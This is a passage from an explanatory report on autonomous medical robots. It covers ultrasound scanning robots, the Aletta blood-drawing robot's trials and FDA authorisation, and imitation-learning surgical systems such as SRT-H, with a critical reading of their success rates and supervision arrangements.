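An ultrasound robot can't get an image unless gel has been applied to the skin. Almost all the joints that ARTHUR failed to assess were in the ring and little fingers, where Ammitzbøll-Danielsen and colleagues think the gel may have slid off. The robot might have failed more often without the nurse.

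Whether a robot counts as autonomous can depend on who chooses the starting point. *Review of Linear-Array-Transducer-Based Volumetric Ultrasound Imaging Techniques and Their Biomedical Applications* describes a "fully autonomous" carotid robot that captured the artery in 86.1% of attempts on people. Qin and colleagues class what seems to be the same robot as semi-autonomous, because a physician had to help choose the starting position and path. A clinic without a physician can't use a robot that needs this help.

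Most automatic systems also need patients to lie still or hold their breath, according to Qin and colleagues. The volunteers whose livers were scanned for *From Freehand Demonstrations to Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound* took a deep breath and held it. Someone with pneumonia or dementia may be unable to do this, whereas a sonographer at the bedside can wait for a good moment and try again between breaths. Antolin and colleagues excluded people with conditions that made it hard to move or breathe, so even their remote scans provide little evidence about such patients.

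### When the scan goes wrong

The first fallback is a force cut-off. Zheng and colleagues limited the force in software and fitted a mechanical clutch that limits how hard the arm can push even if the software fails. After more than an hour of continuous use, the force signal occasionally dropped out, and the robot paused and reconnected the sensor before continuing. Without that pause, the controller might have treated the missing signal as zero force and pressed harder.

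The robot should withdraw the probe from the skin before it stops, because freezing in place is unsafe while the probe is pressing on someone. If the arm locked with the probe pressing at 10 newtons and the patient's abdomen then rose by 10 millimetres with a breath, the force would double to 20 newtons, given the stiffness in the earlier example. An emergency button that cuts the power should leave the arm loose enough for a person to push away.

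A robot can safely lift the probe during almost any diagnostic scan, because the patient loses only an image and the robot can start again. That makes ultrasound a good task for trying autonomy. Lifting the probe could cause harm if the image is guiding a needle, as it does in the blood-drawing robot Aletta, because the needle may already be in the patient's arm when the image disappears.

A robot's design also affects how it can move away from the patient. *Beyond hospital reach* (2025) describes a lightweight liver-scanning robot that staff strap to the patient's abdomen. The developers tried it at a Beijing hospital on 11 people for each of three standard views. Because it moves with the patient, it should cope better than an arm on a stand when the patient shifts on the bed. But it can't back away as an arm can, and someone may have to undo the straps.

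If the robot still can't get a usable view after withdrawing and trying again, it could return control to a remote sonographer. This would be most useful in clinics without their own sonographer. None of the trials of automatic scanning described here tested this handover, and in Zheng and colleagues' trial the person who could take over was in the room.

When the remote sonographer takes over, their mock probe is unlikely to be at the same angle as the real one. If control passed immediately, the arm could swing to match it while touching the patient. It would be safer for the robot to hold the probe off the skin until the two were aligned, then let the sonographer lower it again. The sonographer would also need to know what the robot had already scanned and why it stopped. *RAG-RUSS* (2026) presents carotid-scanning software that explains its decisions during the examination, and a record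 of such explanations could save the sonographer from starting again. If the connection has failed as well, the robot should keep the probe clear of the patient and alert the assistant, who can move the arm aside and book another scan.

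## Aletta: an autonomous blood-drawing robot

Aletta, a robot made by the Dutch company Vitestro, draws blood from a patient's arm by itself, which staff otherwise do by hand. Vitestro does not appear ever to have had a remote operator control it. The robot works under supervised autonomy, with someone on site who is trained to draw blood.

For *The Robot Will Now Take Your Blood*, Bristow (2025) interviewed Toon Overbeeke, who founded Vitestro in 2017, and Luuk Giesen, its chief medical officer. The engineers began with the two hardest parts, finding a vein and inserting the needle, and in 2019 the first prototype drew blood from Giesen. They then automated the rest, from the tourniquet to the bandage. Aletta therefore became more autonomous one step at a time, while staff beside the patient did the steps it could not yet do.

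According to Medtech Insight's *Bleep Bloop Blood*, the robot received the CE mark on 28 August 2024, and Vitestro planned to supply only a few selected hospitals for the first year. The company told Mesko (2026, *What Really Happens When a Robot Draws Your Blood*) that the robot had drawn blood almost 10,000 times in clinical settings by January 2026.

### One blood draw

Before the draw, a staff member labels the tubes and loads them into a cartridge. The order of the tubes matters because traces of an additive from one can spoil the sample in the next. The robot shows the patient where to put their arm, and the patient or the supervisor presses a button to start.

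Aletta first images the arm with near-infrared light. Haemoglobin in the blood absorbs this light, so veins look dark to the camera. The robot uses the picture to model the arm and choose a starting position for its ultrasound probe. The picture doesn't show how deep or wide a vein is, so the probe then moves over the arm to measure the vein's depth, diameter and direction. Meanwhile, the robot sprays the skin with alcohol, which disinfects it and carries the sound waves, so nobody has to apply gel.

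An artery can look much like a vein on an ordinary ultrasound image, so Aletta also uses Doppler ultrasound to detect the direction of blood flow. In the arm, arteries carry blood towards the hand and veins carry it back. If the software finds no vein that meets its criteria for size, depth and orientation, the robot doesn't attempt the draw, and a phlebotomist takes over.

If it does find one, Aletta tightens a tourniquet, inserts the needle and waits for blood to flow. It fills the tubes one after another and turns each over to mix the blood with the additive. The needle stays still while the tubes change, as patients had told Vitestro they wanted, and a cover hides it from view. The robot then withdraws the needle and applies a bandage that presses on the puncture. In a small percentage of cases, staff have to press for longer. The median time from tourniquet to bandage was two and a half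 minutes in trial results that Albert (2025) reported in the pathology magazine *CAP TODAY*.

The supervisor checks that the tubes filled in the right order and that each holds enough blood. A trained person cleans the robot between patients, and someone carries the samples to the laboratory.

Aletta's software generates the options, selects a vein and draws the blood without needing anyone to approve its choice. Of the four functions described in the first section, the robot shares only monitoring with a person.

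### Stopping with a needle in the arm

A patient can pause or stop the procedure any time before the needle goes in. After that, the patient or the supervisor can press an emergency button. According to the US regulator, the FDA, if the patient moves too much, the needle detaches automatically and the draw stops. Other sensors can pause the robot and alert the supervisor.

If the robot held the needle rigidly while the patient's arm pulled away, the needle could tear the vein. Detaching the needle prevents this, but the FDA does not specify whether the detached needle stays in the arm. If it does, someone has to remove it. A blood draw ends safely only when the needle is out, the tourniquet is loose and something is pressing on the puncture. Aletta does all three itself at the end of a normal draw, but after a sudden stop it may need a person to complete them, so the supervisor has to be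 close by.

When a patient is about to faint, a phlebotomist may notice them turning pale and withdraw the needle before they slump, but a movement sensor may react only once the arm has moved. Vitestro told Mesko that patients faint about as often with Aletta as with manual draws, and that special chairs reduce the risk of a fall.

### How the ADOPT trial worked

Vitestro developed and tested the robot in a long trial, ADOPT. The registry entry, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023), lists several phases and a planned total of 13,618 participants.

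| Phase | Planned participants | Purpose | Relation to the manual draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 1,500 | Improve the imaging | The robot uses no needle |
| A | Up to 1,500 | Develop the technology | The robot's draw is extra |
| B1 | 374 | Show that the robot is not unacceptably worse than manual drawing | The robot's draw is extra |
| B2 and C1 | Up to 1,500 | Develop it further | The robot's draw is extra |
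| C2 | 8,744 | Test the robot with all its functions | The robot's draw replaces the manual one |

Phase B1 had to finish before B2 and C1 could start, and B2 had to finish before C2. This order is sensible because patients' test results depended on the robot only in C2. In the early phases, the laboratory still had a manual sample if the robot failed, although the patient had an extra puncture. The registry entry gives no success rate that the robot had to reach to enter the next phase, so it is unclear how far the phases worked as stage gates.

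The staff's role also changed between phases. At first, a supervisor and an operator did several steps by hand, and features such as the automatic tourniquet came later. Early successes were therefore partly due to the staff's work.

The definition of success also became stricter in C2. Previously, the robot succeeded if any blood flowed into the tubes at the first attempt. In C2, it had to fill all the tubes well enough that nobody needed a second puncture. A success rate that stayed at 95% would therefore be an improvement.

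The trial has since grown. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing* reproduces a later version of the entry, which lists additional phases and 44,658 participants.

HLTH Community's *AI, Robot* (2024) reports early results from 609 participants in the pivotal phase, B1, with a 95% first-stick success rate (blood drawn on the first needle insertion). However, MLO's *Vitestro shares trial results at WorldLab 2024* attributes the 95% to the next phase. The larger number of participants may mean the company combined the two phases.

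### Success with 94.5% or 88.5% of patients

The main results, from three outpatient departments in the Netherlands in 2025, appeared in *Clinical Chemistry* in April 2026. *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), epocrates' summary for doctors, gives the fullest public breakdown of the numbers.

The robot screened 1,743 patients and found no suitable vein in 110 of them. It inserted a needle in the other 1,633 and succeeded at the first attempt in 94.5%, or about 1,543. That is 88.5% of everyone it screened. The two rates are related by a simple formula:

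overall success = (1 − r) × s

Here r is the share of patients the robot refuses, 6.3% in this trial, and s is its success rate when it tries. The 94.5% success rate per attempted patient is relevant to someone about to have blood drawn by the robot, but a manager planning the day's staff needs the 88.5% rate across all patients, because about 200 of the 1,743 still needed another attempt or a phlebotomist.

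Refusing to draw blood is one of Aletta's main safety functions, because a patient it turns away loses only a few minutes, while a failed attempt hurts and can leave a bruise. The first attempt failed in about 90 of the 1,743 patients screened (5%). Published first-stick success rates for trained American phlebotomists range from 93% to 97%. At those rates, phlebotomists would have failed with 52 to 122 patients if they had tried all 1,743. Aletta therefore caused about as many failed punctures as phlebotomists might have, but it collected blood from fewer patients.

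The maker can also raise the headline success rate per attempt by making the robot more selective. If it had refused another 163 patients, including half of the 90 in whom it failed, that rate would have risen to 96.9%, but the share of all patients from whom it drew blood would have fallen to 81.8%. Hospitals should therefore always require both rates.

*Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* gives comparable figures for an earlier Chinese robot.

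| | Aletta | Earlier Chinese robot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the robot examined | 1,743 | 6,016 |
| Refused by the robot | 110 (6.3%) | 50 (0.8%) |
| Needle attempts | 1,633 | 5,966 |
| Successes | About 1,543 | 5,628 |
| Success per attempt | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Success per patient examined | 88.5% | 93.6% |

The two robots' success rates per attempt look almost identical, but the Chinese robot drew blood from a larger share of the patients it examined. Its patients may have had easier veins, and the two studies may have defined success differently, so the larger share doesn't show that it is the better robot.

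In the Chinese figures, another 239 people had been willing to use the robot but were never examined by it, 164 because they had tattoos or scars that ruled them out and 75 because they changed their minds. Including them lowers the success rate to 90%. ADOPT also excluded some people before screening, such as pregnant women and anyone who couldn't follow instructions, so even 88.5% is probably too high for all patients who come to a blood-drawing department.

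### What the comparison with published rates can show

ADOPT's published results are single-arm, so every patient was meant to have the robot and there was no comparison group. Vitestro funded the trial. Giesen designed it and is the paper's lead author, according to Clinical Chemistry Podcast's *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026).

Comparing Aletta with published rates is weaker evidence than comparing it with phlebotomists working in the same departments. The patients behind those rates may have been sicker or had smaller veins, and staff skill varies between hospitals. Gregory Retzinger, who directs clinical pathology services at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, told Albert that the hospital's first-stick rate was about 92%. Against that rate, which is below the published range, Aletta would look better per attempt but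 worse per patient.

Vitestro could have settled this with a randomised trial. It would need about 1,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 94.5% and 96.5%, which is a small number compared with the more than 44,000 patients it now plans to include in its trial.

The comparison is least fair for people whose veins are hard to find. Aletta succeeded at the first attempt in 92.7% of patients who described their own veins as difficult, and epocrates compares this with 75% to 85% for manual draws. But the 92.7% again leaves out patients the robot rejected, and it probably rejected a larger share of this group than of others. Its overall success rate in this group would fall below 85% if it rejected more than about 8% of them, and below 75% if it rejected more than 19%. Neither epocrates nor Vitestro (2026), the company's own announcement, gives the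 rejection rate for these patients or reports how often phlebotomists succeeded with the 110 people the robot rejected.

The rate was 93.4% in older patients and 97.4% in those with a body mass index above 30. The second figure is plausible because ultrasound can detect veins that fat prevents a phlebotomist from seeing or feeling. Refusals could also partly explain that figure.

Earlier figures from the company were better. In July 2025, Bob Gerberich, Vitestro's commercial head for North America, told Albert that the robot succeeded at the first attempt in 99% of patients with difficult veins. He also reported a haemolysis rate below 0.1% and no adverse events caused by the device. These results may come from a smaller group of patients or an earlier phase, but a hospital that had relied on them would have expected too much of the robot.

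### Side effects, sample quality and preference

Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of draws, or about ten patients. All were mild, and The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026) mentions fainting reactions and small bruises. Follow-up lasted a week and was passive, so the team could have missed problems that patients did not report. A serious injury, such as nerve damage, could also be too rare to appear in 1,633 draws. The section on safety cases explains how much can be concluded from a record without serious events.

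Haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells, affected 0.3% of the samples. The burst cells release their contents, which can make a potassium result, for example, look falsely high. The laboratory may then have to reject the sample and call the patient back. Giesen said in the Clinical Chemistry Podcast that the rate was very low compared with manual draws at the same sites. If so, that comparison is better evidence than one with published rates, because the local laboratories and patients were the same. It is weak evidence about emergency departments, where Gerberich put haemolysis at up to 30%, because patients there are sicker and staff are more hurried.

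The Pathologist also reports that laboratory results from the robot's samples were equivalent to those from phlebotomists' samples. Showing equivalence requires drawing blood from the same people by both methods. ADOPT's phase B2 included such paired draws, one in each arm, but the single-arm results described by epocrates could not establish equivalence on their own.

About 90% of patients rated the pain as similar to or less than that of a manual draw. Vitestro also reports that 82% would prefer Aletta next time or had no preference, but this doesn't show how many preferred the robot. The other 18% would rather have a person, even though they had all agreed to try the robot.

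The company's other acceptance figure is weaker. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, 86% of 78 outpatients were willing to let Aletta draw their blood, but Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Patient Acceptance Evaluation For The Autonomous Robotic Phlebotomy Device* describes a non-functional version of the robot that never used a needle. People may feel differently when they expect a puncture.

### A paired test of China's MNS R600

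A hospital in Zoucheng, China, compared another robot, the MNS R600, with its nurses. The robot, made by a Beijing company, finds veins with visible and near-infrared light rather than ultrasound. On 8 April 2025, 63 healthy volunteers aged 23 to 73 took part in a test designed to have both the robot and a nurse collect blood from each of them within five minutes.

The robot succeeded at the first attempt in 60 of the 63 volunteers (95.2%), while the nurses' rate was 100%. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the robot's rate runs from about 87% to 99%. The comparison may also overstate the nurses' advantage. The volunteers were told there would be no manual draw if the robot failed, which suggests the nurses never tried the three people whose veins the robot had missed.

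The robot was slower, taking a median of 135 seconds against the nurse's 65. Of the volunteers, 47% said the nurse hurt more, 11% said the robot hurt more and 42% said they hurt the same. Before the test, 5% would have chosen the robot. Afterwards, 27% would, 33% preferred a nurse and 40% said it depended on the situation. These results give a clearer picture than Vitestro's 82% because volunteers could answer "it depends".

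In a paired test, differences between people can't explain differences between samples. The robot filled the clotting-test tubes closer to their target than the nurses did, and several clotting results differed slightly but consistently between the two methods. All the differences were within the limits that Chinese laboratory standards allow. The robot used a thicker needle than the nurses, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the robot. The signs of haemolysis were contradictory. Potassium, which leaks from burst cells, was higher in the robot's samples, but an enzyme that also leaks from them was higher in the nurses' samples.

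ADOPT included far more people than the Zoucheng test, and many of them had difficult veins, but its published results had no comparison group. The Zoucheng test included a comparison, but because it involved only 63 healthy people, it could not show how the robot would perform on the patients who most need a skilled phlebotomist.

### The US authorisation

On 19 August 2026, the FDA authorised Aletta as the first standalone robot that can draw blood from the arm without hands-on help. The authorisation covers adults in outpatient settings. A supervisor trained in phlebotomy must oversee the robot and can oversee up to three robots at once.

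Vitestro used the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. Device makers in the US normally avoid the most demanding approval process by using the 510(k) route, which requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Aletta couldn't use that route because no similar robot was being sold. Without De Novo, US law would have put Aletta in class III, the highest-risk class, simply because it was new.

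Under De Novo, the FDA can place a device in class II if it knows enough to write *special controls*, which are requirements for that type of device. These controls and the general rules for all devices must together give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, as the agency explained in an order on another company's product (FDA, 2021). Aletta's special controls cover labelling, performance testing and clinical testing.

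They will also apply to Aletta's competitors. MedTech Dive reports that later blood-drawing robots can reach the US market through the 510(k) route if they meet the same controls. If the controls set a success rate per attempt but don't limit how often a robot may decline to try, a weaker robot could pass by attempting only the easiest veins.

Neither the FDA's classification order, which would contain that wording, nor its decision summary, which would normally describe the evidence, appears to be public yet. The announcement gives only the outcome, that Aletta's success rate "when it proceeds with a stick" was comparable to or better than that of trained phlebotomists, and that this held for patients with difficult veins and for a range of skin tones and states of health.

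Patient Care Online's *FDA Authorizes Aletta Robotic Blood Draw Device for Outpatient Use* (2026) lists the study's size, success rates, comparison method, confidence intervals and types of adverse event as missing. According to epocrates, the clinical data the FDA reviewed are unpublished, so ADOPT's published figures may not be the ones that persuaded the agency.

The limit to adult outpatients excludes several uses Vitestro wants to pursue. Gerberich described emergency departments as a next step, and mentioned blood donation and inserting drips as later uses. Aletta's record in finding veins would be useful evidence for all of these. But a drip stays in the arm for hours or days, and safe blood draws lasting two and a half minutes don't show whether a drip inserted by Aletta would remain safe for that long.

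### One supervisor for three robots

Giesen compares the supervisor's role to that of a shop assistant at the self-service tills. The supervisor reassures patients, helps them use the robot and watches for problems, as well as loading, checking and cleaning. Vitestro also gives the supervisor a display that shows what supplies each robot has left and what actions it needs.

If each patient occupies a robot for four minutes and then needs two minutes of the supervisor's time for cleaning, tubes and checks, one robot could draw blood from ten patients an hour, and three could draw from 30. But the supervisor would be busy for all 60 minutes and have no time to watch anyone. If the supervisor's work took three minutes per patient, the supervisor could keep up with only 20 patients an hour, and the third robot would add little.

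These times are invented, but the trial's results show how often patients would also need a person. If 88.5% of draws succeed at the first attempt, all three draws in a group will do so about 69% of the time, and in the other 31% at least one patient will need another attempt or a manual draw. A supervisor who is drawing blood from that patient can't respond quickly to the other two robots. A department therefore needs a second phlebotomist nearby, which fits Giesen's expectation that some phlebotomists will keep drawing blood by hand while others supervise.

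Even so, the robots could save a lot of staff time. If a manual draw takes five minutes, 30 patients need 150 minutes of a phlebotomist's time. In the first example, they would need 60 minutes of the supervisor's time and about 17 minutes of a colleague's, to draw blood from the three or four patients the robots can't manage. A department that wants the supervisor to have time to watch would save less. The section on remote supervision covers the general limits on how many robots one person can oversee.

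### What the planned US trial should answer

According to Albert, Vitestro hoped to begin a five-month US trial in early 2027 at the Mayo Clinic, Northwestern Medicine and Baylor Scott & White Health. If the trial starts then, the robot will already be authorised. Brooke Katzman, a laboratory director at the Mayo Clinic, is due to lead the trial. She is also an author of the ADOPT paper, and the Mayo Clinic has invested in Vitestro, so an independent analysis of the data would be valuable.

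In the first phase, both the robot and a phlebotomist will draw blood from healthy volunteers. The team will compare the results of common tests, how full the tubes are and haemolysis-sensitive measurements. This should answer the question the Zoucheng test left open, if the robot and the phlebotomists use the same size of needle. In the second phase, only the robot will draw blood from patients whose doctors have ordered tests, and the team will record first-stick success, haemolysis and adverse events.

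The second phase would be more informative if the hospitals randomly assigned patients to the robot or a phlebotomist before the robot looked at their veins. The robot's refusals would then count in the comparison. Such a trial could show whether patients with difficult veins do better with Aletta. Overbeeke originally built the robot to help these patients. He got the idea from a friend whose father had cancer and went through a series of missed punctures.

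Katzman expected to have one supervisor per robot at Mayo, partly because staff would need time to obtain consent. The trial would then provide no direct evidence about having one person supervise three robots, which the FDA has already allowed. The hospitals could add a short final stage to test this arrangement, measuring how quickly the supervisor responds to alerts and how long patients wait.

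### Who is responsible

Shroff (2026), in *Aletta brings autonomous robotics into routine blood collection*, argues that hospitals have to settle who decides whether a patient is eligible, when the supervisor should intervene, what happens after a failed attempt and who is responsible for an injury.

Someone has to ask patients whether an arm is unsuitable before the robot draws blood, because the robot can refuse an arm only for problems it can detect. ADOPT also excluded paralysed arms, arms on the side of a mastectomy with removed lymph nodes, and arms with a fistula, a surgical connection between an artery and a vein that many dialysis patients need. A fistula enlarges the vein, so an arm that nobody should puncture might look like an excellent choice on ultrasound. Checking with the patient could become a weaker safeguard if Vitestro achieves its aim of letting experienced patients use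 the robot unaided, because a patient's health may have changed since the last visit.

Staff also remain responsible for matching the patient to the tubes. When Albert described the robot in 2025, it had no connection to the laboratory's computer system, and staff labelled and ordered the tubes by hand. A supervisor with three robots could put one patient's cartridge in another patient's machine, and the doctor would receive the wrong person's results even if the draw itself went perfectly. Vitestro plans a connection that would check the patient's identity and the order of the tubes. Waiting for it before assigning three robots to one person would be safer.

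The hospital needs a rule on whether the robot may try again after a failed attempt. ADOPT's phase C2 allowed a second automated draw. A second attempt may be reasonable if the patient moved, but less so if the robot misjudged the vein. The patient should be able to have a person draw the blood instead, and the robot's failed attempt should count towards any limit on how many times staff may try.

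Responsibility is hardest to assign when a patient is injured, because the supervisor didn't choose the vein or guide the needle and may have been helping someone else. It would be unfair to blame the supervisor for a puncture they had no chance to prevent. It would be fairer to hold the maker responsible for the robot's choice of vein and the movement of its needle, the supervisor for eligibility checks and the response to alerts, and the hospital for having enough staff. To determine who was at fault, investigators would need the ultrasound images and a record of the needle's path, so a hospital should secure access to both in its contract before using the robot on patients.

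## Surgical and nursing robots that learn from remote operation

When a surgeon operates through a robot, the system can record what the surgeon saw and how the instruments moved. In *learning from demonstration*, engineers use such recordings of people performing a task to train a robot's control software. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, put the number of operations with the da Vinci robot at about 3.15 million in 2025, so remote operation could in principle supply a large amount of training material.

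So far, researchers have mostly used much smaller datasets made for the purpose. Software trained on them has completed part of an operation on organs from dead pigs and has removed the appendix from a few live rabbits. Surgeons have also operated on live pigs by steering humanoid robots, which tested remote control rather than autonomy. None of these tests involved a human patient.

### One grasp, recorded and copied

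*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Johns Hopkins University recorded part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs. The person at the console first grips the neck of the gallbladder with forceps. Thirty times a second, the system saves images from the endoscope (the camera surgeons put inside the body) and from small cameras on the instruments. It also saves the position and angle of each instrument's tip and how far its jaws are open.

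Each moment provides an observation paired with an action. The observation is what the cameras show, such as the open forceps a centimetre to the left of the gallbladder's neck. The action is what the operator did next, such as moving the tip two millimetres to the right. A four-second grasp yields 120 pairs, and the whole collection of about 20 hours holds roughly two million.

Engineers then train a model, called a policy, to predict the action from the observation. In the simplest version, training adjusts the policy to make its average error as small as possible:

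L = (1/N) Σ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here N is the number of pairs, oᵢ is an observation, aᵢ is the action the operator took, and π(oᵢ) is the action the policy predicts. The policy learns from these pairs where to grip a gallbladder, so nobody has to write a rule for it. When the robot works by itself, it carries out the predicted action, takes new pictures and predicts again.

Small faults in the recorded pairs of images and movements can ruin a policy trained on them. Yee and colleagues recorded surgeons by attaching sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments. In an early version, the insertion-depth reading arrived about a third of a second late, so each image was paired with a movement from the wrong moment. In simulation, the policy lifted the appendix in 81% of attempts when they corrected the delays and in 19% when they didn't. They also left the jaw opening out of the policy's observations,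 because a policy that received this reading learned to keep closing the jaws whenever they were already closed.

How reliable a learned policy must be depends on the task. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates learned policies on suture following, in which a robot helps with the thread while a surgeon stitches. If such a robot failed on one stitch in ten, the surgeon could handle the thread instead. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in a robot that places clips on an artery.

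### How small errors build up

Skilled operators rarely miss, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from a miss. If the policy moves the forceps five millimetres too far, the cameras show a view that was rare in its training data. Its next prediction is less reliable and may take the forceps further off course.

Suppose the policy has a small chance ε of entering an unfamiliar situation at each step and never recovers once it does. Over a task of T steps, it will spend an average of about εT²/2 steps in unfamiliar situations, as long as εT is well below one. If the chance is one in 1,000 per step, that is about 45 steps in a ten-second task of 300 steps. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number. If the robot can recover within ten steps, the average falls to about three, and doubling the length of the task only doubles it.

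Engineers can teach a robot to recover from mistakes by recording people demonstrating the recovery. For the gallbladder data, operators deliberately put an instrument in a bad position, then showed how to correct it. Engineers can also let the trained policy control the robot while a person watches and supplies the right action whenever it goes wrong. They then add these corrections to the training data and retrain the policy. This method, known as DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), covers the mistakes the policy actually makes, which the engineers may not have anticipated.

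In a hospital, every takeover could supply such a correction, much as Diligent uses data from its fleet to train Moxi. But people correct only the mistakes they notice. Retraining also changes the software that the hospital tested. The section on safety cases covers how much new evidence such an update needs.

A policy that accurately predicts recorded actions can still fail when it controls a robot, because its mistakes change what the cameras show next. Yee and colleagues therefore chose among 31 designs by letting each one control a simulated robot. Shadow mode has the same weakness as a test on recordings, because the robot doesn't carry out the software's proposals and the test can't show their consequences.

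### SRT-H on removed gallbladders

The Johns Hopkins team used the gallbladder recordings to train SRT-H, software that controls a research version of the da Vinci robot. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders not used in training, and it completed its part of the operation on all eight without human intervention.

Before removing a gallbladder, a surgeon has to clip and cut the duct that carries its bile and the artery that supplies its blood. The robot grips the gallbladder, puts three clips on the first tube, cuts it, and then does the same to the second. Hansen and colleagues divide this into 17 tasks, including each return to the starting position to reload a clip or change instruments. Long sequences are difficult because one failure can spoil the whole sequence. If each task succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would complete all 17 in 84% of operations.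 At 95%, it would do so in only 42%.

SRT-H deals with this by using two models, according to the team's page on *SRT-H* (2025). The upper model, the planner, turns the camera images into a short instruction in ordinary language, and the lower model turns the instruction into movement. The planner also produces a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a signal that determines whether the lower model receives the main instruction or the correction. The lower model learned to carry out corrections from the recordings of recoveries.

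ZME Science reports that the software corrected itself about six times per operation. In one case, the clip applier was heading for both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one. These corrections are the most interesting result because they show the robot recovering from errors that might otherwise have built up. But at about six mistakes per operation, it would have to catch all but about one in 600 to complete 99% of operations without leaving one uncorrected, and the eight tests contained only about 48 mistakes. Although all eight tests succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level.

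SRT-H learned from more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 organs, performed by two research assistants who had no clinical jobs and were trained by a surgical resident. The organs were easier to work on than a living patient because people had already separated the two tubes from the surrounding tissue, a third robot arm held the gallbladder upright, and a clamp kept the bile in. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes SRT-H as needing "only routine help from humans", which probably means reloading clips and changing instruments.

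Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. If the team selected the eight test organs in the same way, the 100% success rate applies only to ordinary gallbladders. Surgeons can't exclude patients this way, because a crossing artery may become visible only during the operation. The software would need to recognise such anatomy and hand over to the surgeon, as Aletta leaves a patient without a suitable vein to a phlebotomist. The team would then have to report how often the software handed over as well as how often it succeeded.

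The tests support the claim that software can learn a long surgical sequence and correct many of its own errors on prepared organs. This is more limited than the claim made by Axel Krieger, one of the developers, who said the work brings closer autonomous systems that can cope with the "messy, unpredictable reality of actual patient care" (Danford, 2025). SRT-H was also slower than a human surgeon (Danford, 2025). Despite its title, the introduction to Science Friday's interview with Krieger, *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), describes the robot as completing only a portion of a gallbladder operation.

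### Learned surgery in live rabbits

Organs removed from the body don't bleed or move with breathing. SRT-H reports that the software still performed well with red dye imitating blood, but dye doesn't keep covering the view as a bleeding artery does.

Robots had operated autonomously in living animals before SRT-H. In *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021), a robot called STAR joined sections of intestine in live pigs through small incisions. Its software proposed plans for the stitches, and the operator chose one. STAR relied on planning software that engineers had written and on markers attached to the tissue, rather than learning from recordings.

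Yee and colleagues, from Seoul National University and the company Rosota, tested a learned policy in live animals in 2026. Surgeons used the hand-held instruments to record 849 usable demonstrations in four rabbits. Two robot arms controlled by the policy then operated on four other rabbits and removed the appendix in three. With so few animals, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

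A surgeon supervised and pressed a key to select the next phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, moving the cutting instrument into place or cutting. The software was meant to recognise the phases itself, but recognition failed with the endoscope used in the live operations. A policy that processes only short stretches of video cannot track how far the operation has progressed, so the result depended on the surgeon's key presses. The arrangement is close to Level 2 on Yang and colleagues' scale, where a person starts a specific task and the robot carries it out.

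The robot cut with an electric current, which adds a hazard that scissors don't have. The software could switch the current on only after passing five checks. For instance, it had to request the current twice in a row, the jaws had to be closed, and a person had to release a safety lock. This is a sensible way to use a learned policy, because the checks still apply when the policy makes a bad prediction.

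Yee and colleagues also trained the policy on recordings from dead rabbits before training it on recordings from live ones. The extra training changed none of the policy's decisions during the live operations. If the same is true of pigs, SRT-H's 18,000 demonstrations may help less in a living body than their number suggests. The comparison is not conclusive, because the team also changed the sensors and the cutting instrument between the two sets of recordings.

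Their method could provide many more recordings from living patients. In a US sample from 2012 to 2019, surgeons performed about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations with hand-held instruments, whose movements nobody records. A sensor on the instrument would let engineers learn from these operations too.

### Humanoids steered by surgeons in live pigs

Liang, Thareja and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tested whether a humanoid robot can hold surgical instruments well enough for a surgeon to operate through it (*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, 2026). They used the Unitree G1, a relatively cheap commercial humanoid. The surgeon wears a headset that shows the endoscope's view and moves two hand controllers. The robot copies the movements with instruments that a Korean company makes for human hands. The study did not test autonomous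 operation.

Keyhole surgery makes this difficult because each instrument passes through a small port in the abdominal wall and must pivot there without dragging on the tissue. The da Vinci robot holds the pivot point in place mechanically, but the humanoid has to calculate it, using its head camera to locate markers at the ports. A small error at the wrist becomes a larger one at the instrument's tip.

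In bench tests, the tip followed a straight line to within 1.3 millimetres on average, but it was off by about 10 millimetres when tracing a circle 80 millimetres across. Clinical surgical robots are accurate to about one millimetre. The robot also lagged the surgeon by 156 milliseconds, slightly more than the 150 milliseconds that surgical robots should stay below.

The team then compared the humanoid with hand-held instruments and with da Vinci robots. In one task, 18 people, six of them surgeons, moved rubber rings between pegs. In the other, 13 surgeons moved six objects across a board and back. The averages were:

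| | By hand | Humanoid | da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings: error score (lower is better) | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Rings: time in seconds | 64 | 75 | 43 |
| Pegs: time in seconds | 878 | 560 | 118 |
| Pegs: score out of 100 (higher is better) | 70 | 85 | 98 |

The humanoid matched a research version of the da Vinci for errors with the rings, but it was far slower than the commercial model in the peg test. It beat hand-held instruments on most measures, although that comparison is weak evidence about ordinary keyhole surgery. The peg test normally has a limit of 300 seconds, and even the five senior surgeons averaged 450 seconds with the hand-held instruments. These had jointed tips, and the surgeons had practised with them for only about five minutes, so the results may reflect unfamiliar tools more than the limits of operating by hand.

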